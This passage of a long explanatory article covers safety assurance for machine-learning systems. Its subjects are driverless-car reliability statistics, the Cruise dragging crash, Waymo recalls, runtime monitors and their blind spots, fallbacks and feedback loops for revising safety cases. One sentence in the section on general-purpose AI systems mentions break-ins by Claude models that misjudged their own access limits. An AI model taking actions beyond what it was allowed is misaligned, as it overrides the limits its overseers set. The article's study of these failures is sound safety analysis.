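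They applied this version to a simulated underwater robot that recognises six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. For both, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training lowered the underwater robot's estimated error rate. For the wheeled robot, it reduced average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability results showed that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. Engineers can use such a comparison even if they doubt the absolute numbers, as long as the method's errors affect both networks about equally.

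### A model with situations that people can name

The cells in the Siemens example have no meaning to a driver or a regulator. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) instead divides the operational design domain into named situations, such as "rain at night". It keeps a separate record for each situation and updates it as results arrive. The learned component can collect these results in shadow mode, running in the vehicle without controlling it.

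In the standard setting, the estimated success rate in a situation is

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

With no data the estimate is one half, and the two added trials matter less as real ones accumulate. The method also gives an uncertainty of 2/(trials + 2), which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. If the vehicle is 80 percent sure that it is raining, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. To get an overall rate, the method weights the estimate for each situation by how often that situation occurs, and it includes the uncertainties of the estimates in the result.

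Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, assigning each combination a failure rate. The estimates approached the assigned rates but stayed more uncertain for combinations that seldom occurred. This confirms that the arithmetic works when every situation has a fixed failure rate, as in the simulation, but does not test whether real situations have one.

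They then trained an object detector on a large collection of American driving images and counted how many of the people in 10,000 other images it found.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

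The pooled figure is a poor guide to fog at dawn or dusk, despite its apparent certainty. With only 22 people in those conditions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 44 percent, which is still well below the pooled figure. An engineer could use this result to keep the car out of such fog or to collect more images of it. Splitting the data left the overall estimate at 65.3 percent but raised its uncertainty to about 21 times the pooled value, because the calculation now included how little was known about the rare situations.

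The formula treats the 22 people as independent trials, so the real uncertainty is larger if several of them stood in the same foggy street. Herd and colleagues point out that the count also gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as someone directly in front of the car. A share of 65 percent therefore does not mean that the car would hit a third of the people it meets.

With very little data, the estimate depends mostly on the success rate the engineers expected before testing. The test images contained a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. With an expected rate of 50 percent, the formula gives an estimated success rate of 33 percent. An expected rate of 90 percent would have given 60 percent, and 10 percent would have given 7 percent. Herd and colleagues want the high uncertainty in such a case to prompt more testing, which seems more useful than quoting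 the 33 percent.

Mislabelled weather can also distort the estimates for rare conditions. When Herd and colleagues moved even a small share of the clear-day results into the fog record, the fog estimate visibly improved. By their formula, mislabelling 1 percent of the clear-day results would raise the fog estimate from 25 to about 51 percent, because the 42 mislabelled people would outnumber the 22 who were really in fog.

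Defining situations more narrowly would make failure rates more uniform within each one, but most would then contain hardly any data. Herd and colleagues also state that the overall estimate does not account for situations nobody has encountered or conceived. The estimate is a sum over listed situations, so any missing from the list add nothing to it.

### Using what engineers already believe

Before new trials begin, engineers have usually reviewed the design, tested the parts and perhaps operated an earlier version. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the trial results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody holds beliefs that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in a 2011 paper, engineers state only the part of their belief they can defend. The method then fills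 in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident, from the design evidence, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 trials, and they need to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly one in 100,000 if they are right and only just above one in 10,000 if they are wrong, since a clean record is weak evidence against a rate so close to the target. After *n* trials without a failure, their confidence in meeting the target is at least

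0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

This method reaches 95 percent confidence after about 8,300 trials, whereas the rule of three requires 30,000. The reduction depends entirely on the initial 90 percent confidence. If that confidence came from simulations that leave out standing water, the method cannot reveal the omission, and its conservative treatment of the remaining 10 percent does not help.

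### What if the world or the software changes?

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the sample and that the system will stay the same. A driverless fleet violates both assumptions, because it moves into new cities and its developer keeps changing the software. To collect 272 million miles on a single release at 50 million a quarter, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months, without fixing any defects it found in that time. In practice, the software changes much faster. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that between mid-September and early November 2026 the company sent its cars a fix for losing sight of a police officer.

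Waymo pools miles from different releases in most of its safety research. It argues that dividing the data would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking have even pooled systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the whole fleet has affected road safety. Waymo assesses the safety of a new release separately, using a safety case before the release goes out.

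The pooled record is weak evidence on that second question. A new release shares most of its software with the previous one, so earlier miles provide some evidence about its safety, but a small change can create a new danger. The update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses in 2025 caused no known collisions, so it would not have shown up in crash statistics.

Measuring more frequent outcomes partly solves the problem. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the rule of three requires only about 14 million miles without one. Waymo's whole fleet could drive that far in less than a month if it ran a single release. The company could therefore check each major release against the human rate for serious crashes, although not for deaths. Inferring the death rate from that check requires assuming that a software change affects deaths and serious injuries in similar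 proportion. This would be false for a release that rarely crashes but fails to slow down when it does.

To handle changes in the surroundings, Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously from operating data and using software that detects sudden shifts. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS weights old and new observations equally, and leave discounting by age to future work. Discounting makes an estimate more current but discards evidence, which widens the bounds. Neither remedy works until the change appears in the data. The data also have to be good enough, and David Harkey, president of the IIHS, said the current system for collecting them cannot support continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

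### Which claims can a number carry?

The evidence is strongest for averages of fairly common outcomes, in the places and period where someone counted them. Waymo's lower rate of serious crashes in its five cities is one example, and the difference is so large that moderate errors in the human benchmark would not reverse it. Counting failures directly also avoids most of the judgements on which teams of risk analysts have disagreed widely.

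Numbers for a named condition are useful once it has a few hundred independent trials. With fewer, they mainly help in deciding where to test next. A developer can use the estimated share of new situations to judge whether its list of situations is still growing quickly. If 0.4 percent of encounters are of new types this month and 0.1 percent are next month, on the same streets and with the same sorting rules, few common types probably remain unseen, but the dangerous ones may still be among them.

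A number cannot support a claim that a particular release will cause fewer than one death in 100 million miles without a great deal of other evidence. It also cannot support a claim about conditions for which there are no data. Waymo's five cities get hardly any snow, so neither its own miles nor the human benchmark includes snowy roads. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company has begun to introduce a new taxi, the Ojai, that is better equipped for snow, but more miles in Phoenix will not show how often it fails on snowy roads.

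## What happens in a condition nobody modelled, and can the system tell?

A car that nobody has tested on snow could still be safe if it detected the snow and responded appropriately. Engineers would need to know how reliably it detects snow and how its response affects the people around it.

A learned component does not notice such things by itself. Consider a network that sorts objects on the road into cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It calculates a score *s* for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

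*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃)).

Suppose a dog runs into the road, and a network gives scores of 1 for a car, 2 for a cyclist and 6 for a pedestrian. It then gives a probability of about 97.6 percent for a pedestrian. The three probabilities always add up to 1, so none is left over for "something else". Ferreira and colleagues describe this problem in a network trained on a collection of street images with no category for dogs, so any answer it gives for a dog's pixels is wrong.

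Confidence can even rise as the input becomes stranger. The last layer of a typical network computes each score as a weighted sum of features, such as how strongly the image suggests legs or wheels. If an odd image doubles every feature, the scores also double (ignoring constants), to 2, 4 and 12. The probability of a pedestrian then rises to 99.96 percent, although the image may be less like the training data than before. This can happen because the formula uses only the differences between scores, regardless of how many similar images the network has learned from.

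Developers can add a category for unknown objects or have the system reject answers with a low probability. Uber's software had an "unknown object" category in 2018 and used it several times for the woman in Tempe, but it still had to predict where the object would go.

People misjudge unfamiliar situations too, but they often realise that they are confused. In November 2026, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway came up behind police who were creating a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars hold back traffic in every lane. The car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A driver who had never seen a rolling roadblock could probably work out that the police did not want to be overtaken.

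A person's ability to use general knowledge in an unfamiliar situation depends on attention and time. Uber's operator was looking at a phone, and five human drivers in Austin passed the same school bus that the Waymo car passed. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that a car can handle most driving without that knowledge.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was waiting at a red light in San Francisco next to a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the next few seconds from two reports Cruise had commissioned.

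A learned component in the Cruise car predicted that the woman would leave the car's lane before the car reached her. The car therefore kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she was still in the lane. She left it in time, but oncoming traffic made her stop in front of the Nissan. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph.

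About a second later, the software lost track of her, and then recognised her only intermittently. The impact had thrown her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of the car. The software commanded braking and steering half a second after she entered the lane, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane, although Cruise described the collision as unavoidable. A human driver could not have reacted that fast, but Koopman notes that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation.

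The car stopped less than two seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. Its collision-detection software had classified the impact as a side collision. According to Cruise, this led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

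One of the wheels then spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software detected the wheel slip and stopped the car, but it never recognised that someone was trapped. If the car had not stopped then, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

### A fallback designed for a different situation

A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer perform its task safely. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor side collision, because a car left in a traffic lane can be hit from behind or block an ambulance. A software bug had once made about a dozen Cruise cars stop in one junction and block traffic for hours, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). Koopman suspects that criticism of such incidents influenced the design of the pull-over.

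Engineers often call the state a fallback should reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the SAE standard J3016 requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. The pull-over also relied on the assumption that nobody was under the car. Checking this required the woman's location, but the software had just lost track of her. The car's own body partly hid her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them.

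Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them before moving. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. The Nissan's driver, however, braked only after hitting the woman and then fled.

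Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, so a check for broken parts would have found nothing. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the car would have remained stationary with the new software. That would have been much better for this woman, but remaining stationary is another fallback with its own assumptions, because a car that does so after every collision may be on a railway crossing.

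Cruise employees had called tracking a pedestrian through such an accident an "insane hypothetical". Even if nobody could have listed this sequence of events, Cruise could have listed "a person is under the car" as a hazard without knowing how the person would get there. It could then have required evidence that the space under the car was clear before the car moved again after a collision.

### Freeway construction zones

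Waymo's June 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles involved freeway construction zones, a condition that engineers knew well. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the cars in the six Phoenix events did not recognise the ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones because, according to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

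These explanations call for different remedies. If the software does not recognise a construction zone, the car has no reason to slow down. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger recalls that a Waymo car sped up in May despite construction signs and lights. Better training data might help the software recognise such zones. If the software recognises the cones but wrongly ranks another hazard as more important, more pictures of cones will not help.

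Waymo changed the recognition and the ranking, and made its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, so a car can respond before the software is certain. Waymo also enabled remote staff to do more for a car that enters such a zone. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

The update did not prevent 11 new incidents from October onwards. Without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period, nobody outside Waymo can calculate whether it made such errors rarer. Waymo's second recall for closed freeway lanes, in November, covered 4,488 vehicles, and the company was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of that month, according to Rivers.

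### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor runs during operation and signals when conditions, inputs or outputs leave their expected range. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. It includes a simple example of each kind, built for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

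- An *ODD monitor* checks whether the operating conditions are within the operational design domain, often with separate sensors. In the experiment it checked the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and tilted sideways by no more than 10 degrees. Because most such monitors follow written rules, engineers can verify them.
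- An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the input resembles the training data. This one measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, irregularity and amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of these values was extreme compared with the training images.
- An *out-of-model-scope monitor* looks for signs that the learned component is making an error. Dario and colleagues recorded the numbers that the network's last layer produced for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups and put a box around the range of each group. The monitor rejected a detection if its numbers fell outside all the boxes.

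The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An answer counted as correct only if the network marked the runway accurately and reported no other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

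| Monitors in use | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8 percent of all images, and about three in four of those rejections were false alarms. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced accepted errors to about 12 percent of all images, not much worse than the 10.5 percent the monitors achieved. The network was still wrong on more than one in six of the images the monitors accepted.

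The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective. The network was wrong on 38 percent of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 22 percent of those the ODD monitor rejected. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the aircraft in conditions for which the engineers have evidence, since a correct answer outside those conditions may just be luck.

Dario and colleagues then distorted the test images to imitate bad weather and camera faults. The out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitors had different weaknesses. The figures are again shares of all images in each test.

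| Distortion | Network wrong | Errors accepted by out-of-distribution monitor | Correct answers it rejected | Errors accepted by out-of-model-scope monitor | Correct answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

In heavy fog, the out-of-distribution monitor let few errors through because it rejected almost every image. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable if such images are rare. The same monitor missed most errors under frosted blur, probably because the blur changed the four measured properties too little. In strong noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor missed nearly all errors. It relies on numbers from inside the network, so a disturbance that causes the network to make errors can also stop the monitor from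 detecting them.

More sophisticated monitors might do better. The experiment also treated each image separately, whereas a real aircraft could compare successive images and ignore a brief gap. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that adding these monitors makes a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

### How many false alarms are worth one warning?

Most monitors have a threshold that engineers can adjust. A more sensitive setting catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The best setting depends on how rare the danger is and on what the system does after an alarm.

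Suppose that a car cannot handle 100 out of every million scenes it meets. At a sensitive setting, its monitor catches 90 of these and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only one alarm in 112 is real. Let *h* be the chance of harm if the car drives on in a scene it cannot handle, and *s* the chance of harm each time it stops. If stopping prevents the original harm, the monitor improves safety only when

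90*h* > 10,089*s*, or *h* > 112*s*.

With a less sensitive setting, the monitor might catch 50 of the 100 scenes and raise about 1,000 false alarms. It then improves safety if *h* is more than 21 times *s*. The sensitive setting is better only if its 40 extra warnings prevent more harm than its 9,039 extra stops cause, which requires *h* to be more than 226 times *s*. Stopping may be safe enough to meet that condition on an empty side street but probably not on a freeway, so the same car may need different thresholds on different roads.

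If an alarm only makes the car slow down, *s* is much smaller and the engineers can accept many more false alarms, although slowing down will also prevent less harm.

### What no monitor can detect

If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same sensor readings, no monitor that relies only on those readings can tell them apart. Brown water on a road can look the same whether it is 10 centimetres or a metre deep. The system needs another source of information, such as a depth gauge beside the road.

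Even when the sensor readings contain the necessary information, a perfect monitor would be as hard to build as a perfect component. If a network gave a yes-or-no answer on whether someone was in the lane, and a monitor caught every wrong answer, engineers could reverse those answers and the combined system would never be wrong. A useful monitor therefore needs an easier question or different evidence. Cruise's software, for example, detected wheel slip, which is much easier than recognising a trapped person.

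Errors on ordinary-looking inputs are especially hard to catch. Ferreira and colleagues note that even the best vision networks make mistakes on images that resemble their training data. Someone can also deliberately cause a mistake by altering a familiar scene, for example by painting black lines on a road that the network classifies as lane markings. A monitor trained on the same data as the network may not flag either kind of error.

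A monitor of the perception software also cannot correct a bad decision based on accurate perception. If a Waymo car recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, all the images and labels could have been normal. Engineers would need a separate check on the decision, such as a rule against entering a closed lane unless police direct the car into it.

### What should the system do after an alarm?

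Each response relies on an assumption that can fail in an unmodelled condition.

| Response | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Stop | The car is in a safe place to stop |
| Slow down | Lower speed is enough to prevent or reduce the harm |
| Ask remote staff | Someone answers correctly and in time |
| Hand over to a person in the vehicle | The person is alert and has time to understand the situation |
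| Switch to a simpler controller | The backup is ready, and its own sensors still work |
| Adapt during use | The changed behaviour is at least as safe as the old |
| Consult a general-purpose AI system | It understands the scene and answers quickly enough |

Stopping and asking for help both failed on a large scale on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut the power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that they could proceed, and waited for an answer. The requests arrived so fast that a backlog built up.

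Waymo stated in a filing that 829 of its vehicles were in the area affected by the power cut between noon and 11 p.m. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA. The stationary cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The full effect on emergency services is unclear because San Francisco told the state regulator that its records do not give a complete picture.

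Remote staffing that is ample when cars get into difficulty independently can be far too low when one event affects many of them at once. Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine* puts Waymo's remote staff at about 70 for 3,000 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer (a figure invented for this example), the staff can handle about 8,400 an hour. If every car sends one request an hour, they are busy little more than a third of the time. But if 800 cars each reach a dark traffic light every four minutes and request help each time, they send 12,000 requests an hour, and the queue keeps growing.

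Koopman called the disruption an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if staff treat each car separately. Waymo decided to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue for human checks by removing some of them, so it is safe only if the cars seldom needed the checks that were removed.

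In some situations, remote staff cannot help. During a fire near Redwood City, California, police told drivers to leave a freeway by driving against the normal direction of traffic. A Waymo car could not do this even with remote support, and the company had to call 911 and ask officers to drive it away, according to Libero. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that after the San Francisco power cut, a city official complained that police officers and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance".

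### Slowing down, human takeover and backup controllers

*Slowing down* gives the software more time and makes any impact less severe. By the simple braking formula, a car at half the speed stops in a quarter of the distance. Slowing down suits uncertain cases, such as a possible construction zone, but it does not protect against a condition the car must not enter at all. In San Antonio, a Waymo car slowed down and then drove into a flood.

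*Handing over to a person in the vehicle* requires an early warning. A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) travels 250 metres in ten seconds, so if a driver needs that long to look up and understand what is happening, the system has to recognise the problem at least 250 metres ahead. Uber's car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. But an attentive person does not have to wait for an alert, and Koopman thinks a safety supervisor inside the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging. After California barred its driverless cars from freeways, Waymo said it would continue its freeway tests with specialists at the wheel, according to CBS News.

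*A simpler backup controller* takes over when the main software may no longer be safe. Its task is much smaller, such as bringing the car to a halt, so engineers can analyse it more thoroughly. The backup must take over early enough to finish that task. In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 m/s needed about 63 metres to stop on a wet road. If the backup takes over when an obstacle is 50 metres away, the car will hit the obstacle even if the backup works perfectly.

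The backup can avoid some of the main software's errors if it does not have to identify what is ahead. But Ferreira and colleagues warn that a car that stops for everything a laser detects would be too cautious to be useful. Automatic emergency braking is a compromise, and Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest that it could have saved the woman who was killed if Uber had left it on. Engineers also have to check that the backup is ready to take over. Watchkeeper's Side B was not ready when it took over, as it was still on standby.

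### Systems that change themselves

A learned component could adapt to the new condition instead of switching to a backup. When fog appears, for example, a program could adjust the network's settings while the car is driving, until the network's outputs are as confident as they are in clear weather. The new images have no labels, so the program has to use a substitute for correct answers, such as the network's own output. If the network has classified a person lying in the road as road surface, the adjustment can raise its confidence in that error.

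An adjustment that works can still invalidate the safety analysis, because the engineers tested the network with its old settings. Even if the original network passed 3,000 trials without a failure, the adjusted one has not been tested in any of them. It may be better in fog and worse at detecting children at dusk. The engineers can reuse the old result only if they can show that the change did not affect whatever made the original network succeed.

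The monitors can become outdated too. Dario and colleagues point out that two different networks give correct answers on different sets of inputs, so the boxes recorded for one network might accept errors or reject correct answers after that network changes. The problem is worse in a fleet. If 3,000 cars adapt separately, each in its own part of town, they become 3,000 slightly different systems, and a safe mile in one is weaker evidence that the others are safe.

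Engineers can avoid much of this by limiting what may change. A car could estimate the grip of its tyres as it drives and lengthen its following distance on slippery roads. If the engineers have analysed every grip value from 0.2 to 0.8 and the software accepts no value outside that range, the analysis already covers the adaptation. They cannot do the same for a network with millions of settings, so it is easier to change the network offline and test the new version before release, as Epic's customers did when they adjusted their sepsis tool to local records. However, offline changes don't help a car with the fog it is in now.

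### AI systems that can reason about the scene

A general-purpose AI system, trained on a wide range of text and images, might work out what a rolling roadblock is even if no engineer had thought of one. It could answer a car's question in place of a remote assistant. If each car had enough computing power to run such a system, a power cut across the city would not create a queue of requests.

Broad training can help in unfamiliar conditions, as CLIP's results on traffic signs suggested. But identifying a sign is far easier than deciding whether to obey a police officer's instruction to drive the wrong way along a freeway.

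Such a system can also be wrong about its surroundings, as in the break-ins by Claude models that were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A system that can write "I am not sure" may still fail to do so when it should. Response time matters too, because a car at 20 m/s covers 40 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer.

Engineers could reduce the danger of a wrong answer by letting the general-purpose system make the car more cautious but never less so. The system could then make the car hold back behind the police on the freeway, but it could not have made the waiting cars in San Francisco go.

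## How can experience in operation correct the analysis?

A runtime monitor can stop one car within a second, but it doesn't correct the safety analysis. To do that, engineers have to compare their assumptions with what happens across a whole fleet or hospital. Waymo found the cause of its school-bus defect this way. According to its NHTSA filing, engineers identified the behaviour in October 2025 while analysing a rise in how often the cars passed school buses with the stop arm out.

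The feedback loop has five steps, shown here with invented numbers for the school bus.

1. *Turn an assumption into something countable.* The assumption that a stopped car stays stopped becomes the share of encounters with loading school buses in which the car moves off too early. Suppose the analysis allows one in 10,000.
2. *Collect data.* The counts can come from the cars' logs, remote staff, traffic citations and cameras on the buses.
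3. *Compare the data with the analysis.* Suppose the cars move off too early in 3 of 5,000 encounters. If the analysis were right, three or more such events would happen by chance only about 1.4 percent of the time.
4. *Revise the analysis, and restrict or change the system.* Engineers look for the cause. Until they find it, the company can keep the cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day.
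5. *Approve the change.* Someone with the authority to refuse it checks the evidence. The counting then starts again with the new version.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee made the decision in step 5. On 30 October, it approved a software change outside the normal release schedule.

### Safety performance indicators

Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, such a count is a safety performance indicator if it has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. When the count crosses the threshold, engineers treat the claim as violated. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count events that may give a warning before anyone is hurt, such as a fail-safe activating unexpectedly. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point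 out that lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard.

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the dynamic safety case, which engineers keep revising with evidence from operation. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds that the safety argument should remain valid the whole time the vehicle is in service. Engineers therefore have to set thresholds with a margin, so that crossing one prompts a revision before the risk becomes unreasonable.

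A change in the world can also undermine the safety case without immediately making the system dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a distribution shift that invalidates the data on which a monitor's threshold is based. For instance, a fleet's new cameras might produce brighter images. The detector may still work well on these images, but nobody knows how many errors the monitor will now catch at its old threshold.

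Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, worked through an indicator for a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. For each video frame, a monitor divides the number of nearby cones the network missed by the number present. If the result is one half or more, the frame is a violation. After ten frames, with *r* frames free of violations and *s* violations, the monitor calculates

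belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

With eight good frames and two violations, belief is 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty are 0.17 each.

Engineers can then combine this evidence with the test results from before release. In those tests, the network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7 percent. If engineers simply counted ten straight violations as ten more failures, the figure would fall only to 95.3 percent, even though the car might be driving into a building site. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a rule that moves belief directly to disbelief after a violation and restores it slowly when violations stop. In a simulated drive past partly hidden cones, belief in the claim dropped and then gradually recovered. Because the rule deliberately departs from ordinary statistics, the result works better as an alarm than as an estimate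 of how often the network finds cones.

The monitor would be much harder to build on a real road, because the simulator supplied the true position of every cone, whereas a car that misses a cone usually has no record of it. The published rule also counts a frame with no cones as free of violations, so a long drive on an empty road would raise confidence in the cone detector without testing it. Engineers could fix this by counting only frames that contain cones.

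Doing the same for every claim in a large safety case is even harder. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles including too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of automatically updating an argument when the system's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards and tools.

### What hospital records added to a hazard analysis

McDermid, Jia and Habli tried their 2019 framework on the care of patients after an oesophagectomy, an operation that removes part or all of the gullet. Some of these patients develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Beta-blockers help control it, so an error in giving these drugs can be critical.

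The modelled world was a description of the care pathway, the steps that staff are supposed to follow. Analysts examined it with SHARD, a method that applies a set of guide words to each step. For each one, the analysts asked what would happen if staff skipped the step, did it when they should not, did it too early or too late, or got a value such as the dose wrong.

The observed world consisted of patient records, which the researchers analysed with two kinds of software. Process mining software reconstructs the order in which staff carried out the steps. The other kind learns the structure of a Bayesian network, a diagram that links two variables if they are still related after the software accounts for the others. Suppose 12 percent of doses are late for patients who have just changed wards and 4 percent for everyone else. If most ward changes happen at night, and the difference disappears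 when the software analyses day and night doses separately, the software links lateness to the night shift and not to the ward change.

The records showed patterns in the nurses' work that were missing from both the pathway model and the hazard analysis. Hollnagel's contrast between work as imagined and work as done suggests we should expect such gaps, but here the analysts could see where they were.

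Analysts still have to explain such a pattern. A nurse may have skipped a dose because the ward was short of staff, which is a hazard. Or the patient's blood pressure may have been too low for a beta-blocker, in which case the nurse was protecting the patient and the pathway model should include that decision. Either could leave the same missing entry, so the analysts have to ask the nurses why it is missing. They also have to ask how staff fill in the records, because a late entry may describe a dose that the patient received on time.

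This method suits hospitals better than roads in one respect, because patterns can emerge from a moderate amount of hospital data. Staff record the same steps for many patients, and medication errors are far more common than serious car crashes.

### Who decides what to change?

When data contradict the analysis, someone has to work out which part of it was wrong, because the repair depends on the fault. Krentsel and colleagues describe an outer loop around the usual cycle of writing and testing a program. In this loop, the people responsible for the system preserve the evidence, decide what has to change, revise it, repeat the tests and release the new version gradually.

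| Diagnosis | Main repair |
|---|---|
| The program broke a requirement in a situation the model includes | Correct the program and add a test |
| The requirements allowed behaviour that people reject | Revise the requirements and test for the new one |
| The world differed from the model | Revise the model, the tests, the monitors or the limits on use |

The key-value store that did not store anything needs the second and third repairs. Its developers could also add a monitor that compares each value returned with the value the user entered, then release the store to a small group of users.

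Krentsel and colleagues want software agents to write a monitor for every important assumption that can be observed. But an agent that derives the monitors from the same documents as the program may repeat the program's omissions, so people have to review the monitors and add independent measurements.

They expect human judgement to become the scarce resource. An agent can sort logs and suggest causes, but only the people responsible for the system can decide which behaviour is acceptable. To use their time well, the agent should ask when earlier decisions give it no clear guidance. An agent that has processed thousands of refunds below 100 dollars should ask about the first refund of more than 1,000. If nobody is available, it should take only steps it can undo.

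If agents handle all the routine cases, people are left with the rare and difficult ones and get little practice. They can also fall behind. If a system raises 200 alerts a day and each takes a person 15 minutes, that is 50 hours of work a day, enough for at least six people. To detect this, Ratiu and colleagues suggest checking whether an indicator is violated again before anyone has finished analysing the previous violation. If so, they recommend immediate emergency measures, since the analysis can no longer keep up.

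Corrections can also become unnecessary. Krentsel and colleagues mention a rule that doubles a program's waiting time because another service is slow. When someone repairs that service, the rule should be removed, which requires a record of why it exists.

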